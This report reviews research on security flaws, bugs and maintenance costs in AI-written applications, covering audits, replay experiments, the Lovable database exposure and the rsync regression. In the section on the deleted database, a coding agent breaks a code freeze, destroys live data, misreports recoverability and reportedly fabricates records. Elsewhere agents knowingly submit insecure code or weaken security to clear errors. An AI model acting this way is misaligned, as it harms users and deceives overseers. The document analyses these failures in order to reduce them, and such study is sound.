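Anyone who says that progress in AI coding doesn't carry over to security is now wrong, at least about the best agents. In the sixteen months between the releases of Sonnet 4 and Fable 5.1, the secure share of working solutions in Claude Code rose from 14% to 43%. Progress could also speed up. SusVibes builds its tasks largely automatically, so developers could use the same method to create training tasks that reward secure code, just as they already reward code that works. (They would have to keep the training tasks separate from the test, or remembered answers would become an even bigger problem.)

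But the best agents left a known vulnerability in about half of their working solutions to these hard tasks. More capable agents also build larger applications. If flaws per feature halve while the number of features doubles, users face as many flaws as before.

Agents with better models can probably avoid flaws like the one in Django's password check, because all the information they need is in the project or in general knowledge about attacks. But they will still have to ask about access rules that only the owner knows, such as whether a mother may see her seventeen-year-old's appointments.

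## Security flaws in applications already deployed

SusVibes and similar benchmarks test agents on tasks that researchers picked. The clinic's patients would care more about flaws in the finished app. Deng and colleagues looked for such flaws in real vibe-coded applications that anyone could visit.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, such as a settings folder named after Claude, and kept the 9,041 projects that AI had written almost entirely. Of these, 984 were live web applications.

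The median project had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time between a project's first and last commits was just over eight days. At 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 21 hours. Deng and colleagues infer that people probably didn't review these projects carefully before deployment, though commit histories can't confirm this.

### From 11,150 suspected flaws to 1,186

The researchers picked 200 of the 984 live web applications at random and audited them in four steps:

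1. **AI audits.** Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 suspected flaws.
2. **Merging.** The researchers merged duplicates, with help from AI agents, and kept only the flaws that AI-written commits had introduced. This left 2,125.
3. **Trial attacks.** Another agent checked whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point, and tried to build a harmless attack on the live application. This left 1,287.
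4. **Human review.** Two of the researchers independently read the code and examined the live site. They kept a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186.

Human reviewers rejected only about 8% of the findings the agents passed on to them, so the trial attacks had already removed most of the false alarms. The audit also seems to have missed little. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing new. The same method found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a practice application.

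Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities high or critical, the top two of four grades. The most common kind, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, such as open another patient's booking. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

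Larger applications had more flaws, from about two each in those with up to 5,000 lines to about twelve in those with more than 20,000. They had fewer flaws per line, but an attacker often needs only one flaw. The flaws were also unevenly spread. Of the 200 applications, 18 had none, perhaps because some have no accounts or private data to protect. If flaws had occurred at random, at the overall average of 5.9 per application, only about one application in 400 would have had none.

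### No comparison with applications built by people

Deng and colleagues didn't run the same audit on 200 hand-written applications of similar size, so the 91.0% can't show that vibe coding made these applications less secure. The audit was very thorough, using about 14 million tokens per application, and might find flaws in most hand-written applications too.

The paper lists figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard ranking of web security risks. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of applications had broken access control, compared with 64% in this study. But the researchers warn against comparing these figures directly, because the applications and detection methods differ.

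The missing comparison matters much more to someone choosing between vibe coding an app and hiring a programmer than to a patient deciding whether to give the clinic's app a phone number. The patient needs to know how likely the app is to leak the number, regardless of who wrote it.

The sample has other limits. All the projects were open source and showed traces of two particular agents, although the main results held for each agent separately. A publicly available application may also have hardly any users. Some of the 200 may be demonstrations never meant to hold real data, so a flaw rated critical could do little harm in them.

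### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two of the researchers examined the code, commit history and comments behind each flaw and sorted the flaws into eight groups:

| How the flaw arose | Example | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The code breaks a security rule that nobody stated | A page displays text from an outside service without making it safe, so the text can run as a program in the visitor's browser | 55.5% |
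| The agent designs the application as a demo | The application keeps login tokens in the browser, disguised by an encoding that anyone can reverse | 14.7% |
| The agent protects new code but not older code, or the reverse | A new check covers a new group of addresses but leaves eleven older ones open | 9.3% |
| The agent fixes an error by weakening security | Login fails, so the agent adds a second way in with a fixed password written in the code | 8.4% |
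| The agent leaves a security step to the user | The application saves database backups among the project's files, and the user publishes them on GitHub | 6.1% |
| The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | A note says to add a password check later, and until then an email address is enough to log in | 4.2% |
| The agent relies on something that doesn't exist | The code calls an imaginary encryption function, and the application carries on without effective encryption | 1.1% |
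| The instructions themselves are insecure | The project's instruction file says to put a secret key in the public code, disguised by shifting its letters | 0.8% |

The unstated security rules are hidden requirements. Many of them, such as checking permissions on the server or filtering what visitors type, apply to almost any web application, so an agent could follow them without knowing anything about the clinic. Deng and colleagues recommend that developers of coding agents build such rules into the harness as automatic checks, so that nobody has to remember to ask for them.

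Building an application one message at a time can easily leave older code without the protections added to newer code. Suppose the first version of a clinic's application lets anyone open the list of appointments. The owner later asks for a private page for doctors' notes, and the agent adds a login check to that page alone. The new page works as the owner wanted, but anyone can still open the appointment list.

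When an owner pastes an error message without comment, the model may respond with an insecure fix, because making the database refuse fewer requests also makes the error disappear. About 77% of the flaws that arose this way were of high or critical severity, as were 90% of the flaws from postponed tasks.

The shares are less exact than they look because the researchers had to infer causes from what remained in the project. For example, they could count an insecure instruction only if someone had saved it in a file or mentioned it in a comment. Insecure instructions therefore probably caused more than 0.8% of the flaws, and may have caused some of those in other groups.

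### Replaying 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues then tested what makes an agent more or less likely to introduce a flaw. They chose 70 flaws from seven of the eight groups, excluding imaginary functions, which are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to a state without the flaw and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each request three times in each of eight settings, 1,680 runs in all, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had returned.

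The baseline used the middle model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Terra, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other settings changed one thing:

| Setting | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| The request asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| The harness includes extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
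| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The strongest model, Sol | 26.2% |
| The weakest model, Luna | 39.5% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The researchers chose flaws that had already happened once, and some of those would have happened by chance, so the baseline figure doesn't mean that agents had learned to avoid three-quarters of them. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setting, the flaw came back in some of the three identical runs but not in others. An owner who sees an agent write a secure login page once therefore can't assume that it will do so next time.

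Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which flaws returned, even though the request didn't mention any particular danger. It worked especially well for unstated security rules, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. (The 70 flaws over-represent the rarer groups. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,173 flaws in these seven groups gives about 25% for the baseline and 8% for the production request, so the conclusion stays the same.)

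The extra security instructions in the harness also reduced the overall rate, but not the rate for postponed tasks, where the flaw returned in 6 of 21 runs both with and without the instructions.

Detailed technical instructions made the code less secure. After reading the agents' records, the researchers concluded that the agents followed these instructions more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security. But Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an article on the university's security research, recommends giving agents more detailed instructions to get code closer to production quality. Both can be right if the kind of detail matters. An instruction that patients may read only their own bookings sets a requirement and leaves the method to the agent. Instructions to store the bookings in a certain file and fetch them in a certain way can lead the agent to build exactly what was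 described, even if it is insecure. A clinic owner who copies a technical prompt from the internet can't easily tell whether the method it prescribes is secure.

The strongest model did no better than the middle one. The flaw returned in 55 of 210 runs with the strongest model, compared with 54 with the middle one. But these results cover only one family of models, and the later GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol in Endor Labs' ranking.

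The experiment checked only whether the original flaw returned. An agent that avoided it might have introduced a different one, so halving the rate at which the 70 known flaws returned doesn't necessarily halve the number of flaws in an application.

### Agents that notice a danger and leave it

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent had explicitly recognised the danger and still submitted the insecure code. It often wrote a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem. An experienced programmer might act on such a note, but the clinic's owner might never open the file that contains it, or might read it and assume that somebody else will deal with it.

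*Broken by Default* (2026) also suggests that models can recognise many security flaws that they don't avoid when writing code. When models reviewed code they had written, they identified 70 of 89 vulnerabilities that a formal method had proved exploitable. Yet telling models to write secure code lowered the average rate of vulnerable code by only four percentage points, to 60.8%.

This makes a separate security review look promising, but telling agents to "review your changes" hardly helped in the replay experiment. The instruction didn't mention security, so the agents may have checked mainly whether the feature worked. Deng and colleagues propose requiring an agent to stop when it recognises an unresolved danger, instead of letting it finish the task with only a warning.

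### Asking for security in the first request

An owner starting a new app can ask for security before the agent has made any choices. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 build each of six web applications twice. The two requests for each application were identical, except that one ended with general security requirements, such as hashing passwords and checking that a user is allowed to open a record.

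Automatic scanners and manual tests found 51 confirmed problems in the six ordinary versions and 24 in the six with security requirements. In every pair, the version with security requirements had fewer problems. All thirteen problems rated high or critical were in the ordinary versions, including plaintext passwords and administrator sessions that an attacker could forge. The most severe problem let an attacker take over any user's account, and only manual testing, not the scanners, found it.

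If the extra section made no difference, the chance of all six pairs favouring it would be at most 1 in 64. But the agent built each version only once, and one person judged every finding. Six small applications also can't show how much the section would help in general, and Andročec presented the study as preliminary.

In November, Andročec published a much larger test, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026). Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 applications with a paragraph of security requirements and 100 without it. The paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third, from roughly 20 per application to between 13 and 14, with similar reductions for both agents. High-severity findings in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

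But high-severity warnings about third-party code rose from 198 to 344. To meet the requirements, the agents installed more ready-made packages, roughly doubling the average number declared per application. Some were unnecessary, as when agents treated a rule about passwords as a request for a login system. Among Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of the versions with the security paragraph declared a login or session package, compared with 45% of those without it.

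All the warnings that came only from newly added packages involved three packages that need extra build tools during installation. Alternatives that don't need those tools do the same jobs. The 12 applications that used only the alternatives had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged about five. The agents chose the packages themselves, so the comparison isn't randomized, but naming safer packages in the request would be easy to try.

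The larger study counts findings reported by scanners, and nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit them. Most of the improvement was in routine settings, such as missing security headers (instructions that tell a browser how to handle a page safely). Scanners detect these problems well but are bad at checking access rules, such as which patient may see which booking.

Zhao and colleagues found that security hints helped little when agents added features to existing projects. Andročec suggests that instructions help more in a new application because the agent is still choosing its basic settings. If so, the clinic's owner would gain more by including the security paragraph in the first message than in the fiftieth.

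### Lovable's open databases

The best-known security flaw in vibe-coded applications involves the app builder Lovable. A typical Lovable application runs in the visitor's browser and sends requests straight to a database hosted by another company, Supabase. The database therefore needs rules that limit which records each visitor can read or change. These rules are called *row-level security* because each record is a row in a table. If a table has no such rules, a visitor can alter a request for one profile to retrieve every profile.

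On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, noticed a security flaw in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one request, Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users. According to the *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), Lovable denied the problem after Palmer pointed it out on X, then deleted its posts and the site, which later came back.

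Palmer and a colleague wrote a script to look for the same flaw in 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. The script opened each homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, then altered those requests to cover all the data. It found 303 exposed addresses in 170 of the projects (about 10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services.

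The 10.3% and the 91.0% from the audit measure very different things. Deng and colleagues searched the whole of each application for any flaw. Palmer's script looked for one flaw on homepages and never logged in, so the true share of showcase projects with faulty database rules could easily have been above 10.3%.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but, according to Palmer, never gave a proper answer. On 14 April another engineer reported finding the same weakness independently and extracting home addresses and personal debts from several sites. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that this took 47 minutes.

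Lovable then added a security scan, which checked whether a database had any access rules but not whether the rules were right. A table with a rule that lets everyone read everything would pass. When Palmer returned to Linkable in late May, it was checking requests from logged-in users. But Palmer could bypass the rules by removing the proof of login from a request, and was still able to read the data and add a record marked as paid without paying.

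Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, which is a reason for some caution about the account. But the other engineer's discovery supports it, and Lovable acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the flaw on 29 May 2025 as CVE-2025-48757. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. In April, however, Lovable had told users on X that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti reports that after the flaw became public, the company wrote that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

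Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the safer design is to give visitors no direct access to the database. Instead, the application checks what each visitor may see and fetches only that. Direct access can work, Stamos said, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low". The clinic's owner wouldn't know that the app builder had set up direct access.

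The problem extends beyond Lovable. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, Bolt.new, another app builder, leaves row-level security off by default. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Employees had often published these internal tools without their company's knowledge. Many of the other items may be public on purpose.

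### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Researchers at Georgia Tech run Vibe Security Radar, a tracker that looks for AI-written code behind vulnerabilities that have already been reported and fixed. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the tracker starts with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and follows the project's history back to the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, the researchers use a language model to assess whether it caused the problem.

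By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI, 43 of them of high or critical severity. It had scanned 46,831 security notices, but its method needs a traceable fix, and only 24% of the notices had one. The 78 cases are therefore about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 notices it could check.

The number of cases is growing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Georgia Tech counted only about 18 over seven months of 2025.

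The count may have increased because people wrote more code with AI, or left more signatures in their commits. The tracker doesn't measure how much AI-written code the vulnerabilities came from, so it can't give a rate or show whether that code became more dangerous.

The true number of cases is almost certainly higher. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, described the count as a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The AI agent OpenClaw has more than 300 security notices and appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI are missing from its history, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times the number they detect, which would mean 370 to 740 cases based on the 74 confirmed at the time.

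Small private applications hardly appear in these figures. The tracker counts a flaw only if both the vulnerability and its repair are public, and nobody is likely to publish either for one clinic's booking app. But the tracker does reveal a danger that small applications share. Zhao points out that when millions of people use the same models, the same mistake can turn up in many projects, and an attacker who finds it once can search for it everywhere. Palmer's script searched 1,645 projects for one such mistake within a day of its first discovery.

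### Who is supposed to check

The agent makes most of the security decisions, and the user is expected to check them. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and capability. Professional teams also forget tasks and write temporary code, but they usually have reviews and release checks that can catch the resulting flaws, while someone building alone in a week may have neither.

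Zhao advises reviewing AI-written code before it goes into production as one would review a junior developer's pull request, especially where it handles logins and input from visitors. This is sensible advice for a programmer, but the clinic's owner can't do such a review and may not know that one is needed.

Albergotti notes that the operators of online services, rather than the makers of the tools they used, have traditionally been liable for security, and thinks a vibe coding company could reasonably decline to secure its customers' applications. But Albergotti criticizes Lovable for doing so while promising that those applications were secure. Customers who believe such a promise have little reason to pay for a security review.

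Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, argued that novices can't be expected to audit database settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose data by accident. Masad had a commercial interest in criticising Lovable, but his argument fits the evidence. The tool's builder can fix a dangerous default once for everyone, so that thousands of customers don't each have to discover it.

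One such default is for the database to refuse every request unless a rule allows it. A missing rule then breaks a page, which the clinic's owner will notice, whereas with an open database the page works and the owner sees no sign of the leak. But the owner will probably paste the error into the chat, and the agent may fix it by letting everyone read the table. The harness would also have to stop the agent from removing the protection, or at least ask the owner in plain words whether every visitor should be able to see every patient's bookings.

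## Bugs, failures and the cost of upkeep

A secure app can still fail its users. If the clinic's app sometimes cancels the wrong appointment, the fault is in the code and will keep causing errors until somebody repairs it. If the agent deletes all the bookings while changing the colour of a button, the harm comes from the agent's action, and the app's code may have no faults. If hiring a third doctor means changing the same rule in nine places, the app still works but has become hard to change.

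These problems need different remedies, though people often group them together as evidence that vibe coding is unreliable. A good test would catch the wrong cancellation, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the bookings or reveal that the rule exists in nine places.

### CodeRabbit's comparison of pull requests

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that the company attributes to people alone, all from open-source projects on GitHub. The AI-assisted ones averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the others.

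An "issue" here can be anything from a serious bug to a badly chosen name. For critical and major issues alone, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.7. CodeRabbit's main findings for particular kinds of issue were as follows (the examples are invented):

| Kind of issue | AI-assisted compared with human-only | Example in the clinic's app |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times | Cancelling one appointment frees the slot with both doctors |
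| Error handling | Nearly 2 times | The app crashes if a patient leaves the phone number blank |
| Security | Up to 2.74 times | A patient can open somebody else's booking |
| Formatting | 2.66 times | The code is spaced differently from one file to the next |
| Readability | More than 3 times | The function that cancels bookings is called "process" |
| Excessive reading and writing of data | About 8 times, but rare | The app reloads the whole calendar for every slot it displays |

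Every ratio in the table is above the overall 1.7, so the kinds of issue not listed there must have differed less. Among the common kinds, the largest difference is in readability, which affects how hard the program is to maintain more than whether it works today.

CodeRabbit couldn't confirm who had written each pull request, so it looked for signs of AI use and assumed that people had written those without any. This probably makes the difference between the two groups look too small. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests were really AI-assisted and had the AI average of 10.83 issues, the true human average would be about 5.4 and the ratio about 2.0.

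The comparison could also make the difference look too large for other reasons. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so if the AI-assisted pull requests were 1.7 times as long, the two groups would have had the same rate per line. The company also sells AI code review and recommends its product on the same page. Finally, a reviewer can catch an issue in a pull request before it reaches users.

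Independent evidence isn't much stronger. Baumann and colleagues, who studied the SWE-chat logs, found more warnings per line in vibe-coded commits. However, they counted only security warnings, and their ratio may be inflated. Siddeeq and colleagues rate the evidence on short-term quality and defects as weak. CodeRabbit's comparison also dates from December 2025, and AI coding has improved a great deal since.

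### What broke rsync's backups

It can be hard to tell whether AI is to blame for faulty code, even when it helped to write it. A dispute in May 2026 over rsync, a free program for copying files between computers, shows why. After version 3.4.3 came out on 20 May, some users' incremental backups, which should transfer only what has changed, began copying every file again and filling up disks.

Critics noticed that rsync's recent commits credited Claude, and they blamed vibe coding. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (alexispurslane, 2026) reports that 28 of the 34 commits in the release credited Claude, and that a GitHub complaint containing no bug report drew 329 comments.

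Version 3.4.3, a security release, fixed six vulnerabilities. In one, an attacker with access to a shared folder could wait until rsync had checked a path, then replace part of it with a link to somewhere else. Rsync would then read or write files outside the shared folder. The swimming club's double booking came from the same kind of gap between a check and an action. To close such gaps, the developers made rsync refuse any path containing "..", which means "go up one folder", wherever the new protection applied.

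But many people keep their backups side by side. Tuesday's backup refers to Monday's as "../Monday", so that rsync can reuse the files that haven't changed. This path goes up one folder but never leaves the shared folder. The new check rejected it anyway, so rsync ignored Monday's backup without a warning and copied everything.

*Fix --link-dest=../sibling regression from symlink-race hardening* (seanedwards, 2026), a user's investigation done with Claude's help, traced the problem to this check. Rsync's maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, gave the same cause in the note accompanying his own fix. The investigation also found a failure beyond those first reported. Even with rsync's default security setting, a transfer could stop with an error when a file had changed since the last backup.

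The commit that introduced the stricter check lists Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author, according to a copy Parmar (2026, *rsync*) prepared for another software project. The critics were therefore right that AI-assisted code broke the backups. But the credit doesn't show whether Tridgell or Claude decided to refuse every such path, or whether Tridgell would have made the same choice alone.

People had already made a similar mistake. An earlier version of the safeguard, introduced in January 2025, had blocked legitimate links between folders, according to the rsync 3.4.3 release notes (2026). alexispurslane's count lists no Claude commits in the January 2025 release.

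Tridgell denied that he was vibe coding. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* reports him as saying that he designed the project's new test suite himself, used AI for the "grunt work" and reviewed every part. If so, this was vibe coding only in the broad sense. But he was describing the tests, so his account doesn't establish how closely he read the commit that broke the backups. He acknowledged the failures, explaining that he had put security first and that the affected uses were valid but uncommon.

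The project's website, rsync (2026), attributes the release's many problems to gaps in the existing tests and to the lack of wide public testing, which isn't possible before a security release. The tests did not check that backups kept side by side still worked, so anyone who closed the security gap could break those backups and still pass every test, whether or not they used AI.

AI may also have contributed indirectly. Tridgell said that open-source maintainers were receiving large numbers of security reports, many generated by AI. More reports lead maintainers to change more code in a short time, which usually introduces more bugs, even if a person writes every line.

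Version 3.4.4, released on 8 June, checks whether a path leaves the shared folder, so it accepts "../Monday" but still refuses paths that lead outside it. Some systems, including OpenBSD and older versions of Linux, lack the feature this check needs, so rsync still refuses both kinds of path there when the protection is on. The release notes, reproduced by wiz (2026) in *CVS commit*, describe this as "function traded for safety". Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, apologised for the failures and invited volunteers to test the next security release before publication.

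### Whether Claude made rsync buggier

To check whether the releases made with Claude's help were unusually faulty, alexispurslane divided each release's reported bugs by its number of commits. By this measure, version 3.4.3 was worse than about three-quarters of earlier releases, but well within the normal range. Version 3.4.1, which had no commits credited to Claude, was by far the worst.

However, the measure ignores how long users had to find bugs. Most reports count against whichever release was the latest at the time, and 3.4.1 was the latest for fifteen months. Dividing by time instead gives a very different picture:

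| Release | Weeks as the latest release | Bugs reported | Commits (credited to Claude) | Bugs per 10 commits | Bugs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.1 | 67 | 102 | 9 (0) | 113.3 | 1.5 |
| 3.4.2 | 3 | 4 | 50 (9) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3.4.3 | About 2 at the time of the count | 23 | 34 (28) | 6.8 | Roughly 10 |

Version 3.4.3 had far fewer bug reports per commit than 3.4.1, but about seven times as many per week. The weekly figure also has problems, because people tend to report bugs soon after a release and the publicity probably encouraged more reports. Neither measure separates Claude's effect from that of a large, hurried set of security changes, so the evidence doesn't show whether critics are right that Claude made rsync less reliable.

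### An agent that deleted a live database

The best-known case of an agent doing harm while it worked happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to *The Great Software Quality Collapse*, an essay that draws on press reports, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then found that some database queries seemed to return nothing, ran destructive commands, and deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered.

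*The Great Software Quality Collapse* also reports that the agent invented 4,000 user profiles to cover up the deletion and later said it had "panicked". The deletion and the false statement about recovery are much better evidence than these accounts of motive, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation that may not describe the actual cause.

Reviewing the code wouldn't have helped, because the agent did the damage by running commands, not by submitting code. Lemkin's instruction didn't help either, since an instruction only makes an action less likely. Making it impossible requires a restriction outside the model. For example, the clinic's agent could work on a copy of the bookings and have no password for the live database. The harness could also require the owner's approval before any command that deletes data, although an owner who can't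 read the command may approve it anyway.

Such limits are worth having even if agents rarely destroy data. If an agent did so in one of every 100,000 projects, hardly any individual user would see it happen, but a service on which people start 100,000 projects a day would average one case a day.

A backup limits the damage when other safeguards fail, provided the agent can't delete the backup too. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but the first version of the clinic's app had no backup, so the same commands would have permanently erased the appointments.

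### When faster building costs more later

Code that is hard to change can cost more time than the agent saved in writing it. If *S* is the number of hours saved while building the app and *d* is the number of extra hours that each later change takes, vibe coding loses time overall once the number of changes exceeds

*S* / *d*

If the clinic saves 40 hours at the start and each change takes two hours longer than it would have in well-organised code, the advantage is gone after 20 changes. A throwaway tool never needs that many changes. People who warn about "vibe slop" are in effect predicting that the extra time per change will grow as the program does. Better agents could reduce it, since they would also be making the changes.

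Nobody has measured *d* well, so researchers look for signs of it in the code. GitClear, a company that analyses programming work, published an early attempt in 2025, based on 211 million lines changed from 2020 to 2024. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 25% of changed lines in 2021 to under 10% in 2024. Duplicated code increased about fourfold, and the amount of code that programmers rewrote shortly after merging nearly doubled.

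These trends are worrying because duplication is how a rule ends up in nine places. But GitClear's figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from the years of autocomplete and chat assistants, before coding agents were common. They also can't show that AI caused the change, because much else about programming changed in the same period.

Studies of projects that adopt a particular tool can give better evidence of what the tool caused, because researchers can compare the code before and after the adoption date and check whether similar projects without the tool changed at the same time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) examines open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, and concludes that Cursor increased the speed of development in the short term and the complexity of the code in the long term.

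We would expect this pattern if *S* and *d* were both positive. It is better evidence than GitClear's trends, but complexity is only a sign of how much work future upkeep will take. Complex code is harder for people to follow, and it may slow an agent down more or less than it slows a person. The study covers versions of Cursor from 2025 or earlier, so its results may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

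AI review may not prevent maintenance problems, because the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested were weakest at catching hard-to-maintain code. A team that relies on agents to both write and review its code could therefore end up with fewer crashes but more technical debt.

Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found that most comparable sources report short-term productivity gains and higher long-term maintenance costs. They rate the evidence for both as weak, however, because some comparable sources report the opposite. A weak rating doesn't mean that the effect is small, since the ratings reflect how well the findings agree and how solid the sources are. They rate the evidence on long-term productivity and quality as moderate.

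Much of this literature isn't designed to measure effects. Of the 159 sources that discuss outcomes, 109 mention productivity, and 22 of those only assert something about it. Of the 146 sources directly about vibe coding, 58 are empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most of the others are experience reports and opinion pieces.

Long-term evidence is also limited because the practice is so new. The term "vibe coding" is less than two years old, and today's agents are newer still. The compiler in Naur's example deteriorated over about ten years, and no program built with a modern coding agent has been in use for nearly that long.

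## Can reviewers keep up?

Careful review can catch bugs and duplicated code before release, but only if reviewers have time for it. Suppose a team has 25 hours a week for review and each change takes an hour. At 20 changes a week, the reviewers have five hours to spare. If coding agents raise that to 40 changes, the reviewers fall 15 hours further behind every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 150 hours, so a new change waits six weeks for review.

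Delays start to grow before the team reaches its limit. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula for simple queues gives the average time from submission to the end of review, in weeks:

1 / (*C* − *A*)

Here *C* is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a week and *A* is the number that arrive. If the reviewers can handle 25 changes a week and 20 arrive, each change takes a fifth of a week, or one working day, to get through review. If 24 arrive, each takes a whole week.

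To keep up with 40 changes, the team could find 15 more hours, let 15 changes through unread, or cut the average review to 37.5 minutes. Smaller changes and better automatic checks might make the shorter review safe. But reviewers could also reach 37.5 minutes by reading less carefully, and the team's records would look the same either way.

### METR's experiments on time saved

The person who asks a language model for a change usually has to check it before a colleague does. The research organisation METR included this checking in an early experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

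The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Screen recordings of some tasks showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. At these rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup.

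This result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It also counts only the time of the person making the change, not the time a colleague spent reviewing it.

A February update by METR (2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

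METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. So the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

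In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

### One company's attempt to double its output

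Better evidence on review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company sells a customer support platform rather than coding tools, and it took no part in the analysis.

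It reached the target after ten months. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by at least about 1.5, and possibly by the full 2.09 that they observed. Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
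| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request was nearly twice as long as before.

People did review more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with some human review rose from 89 to roughly 211, but the number with none rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra human review was also thin. The typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

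Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. think this is due more to a shortage of reviewers' time than to poor code.

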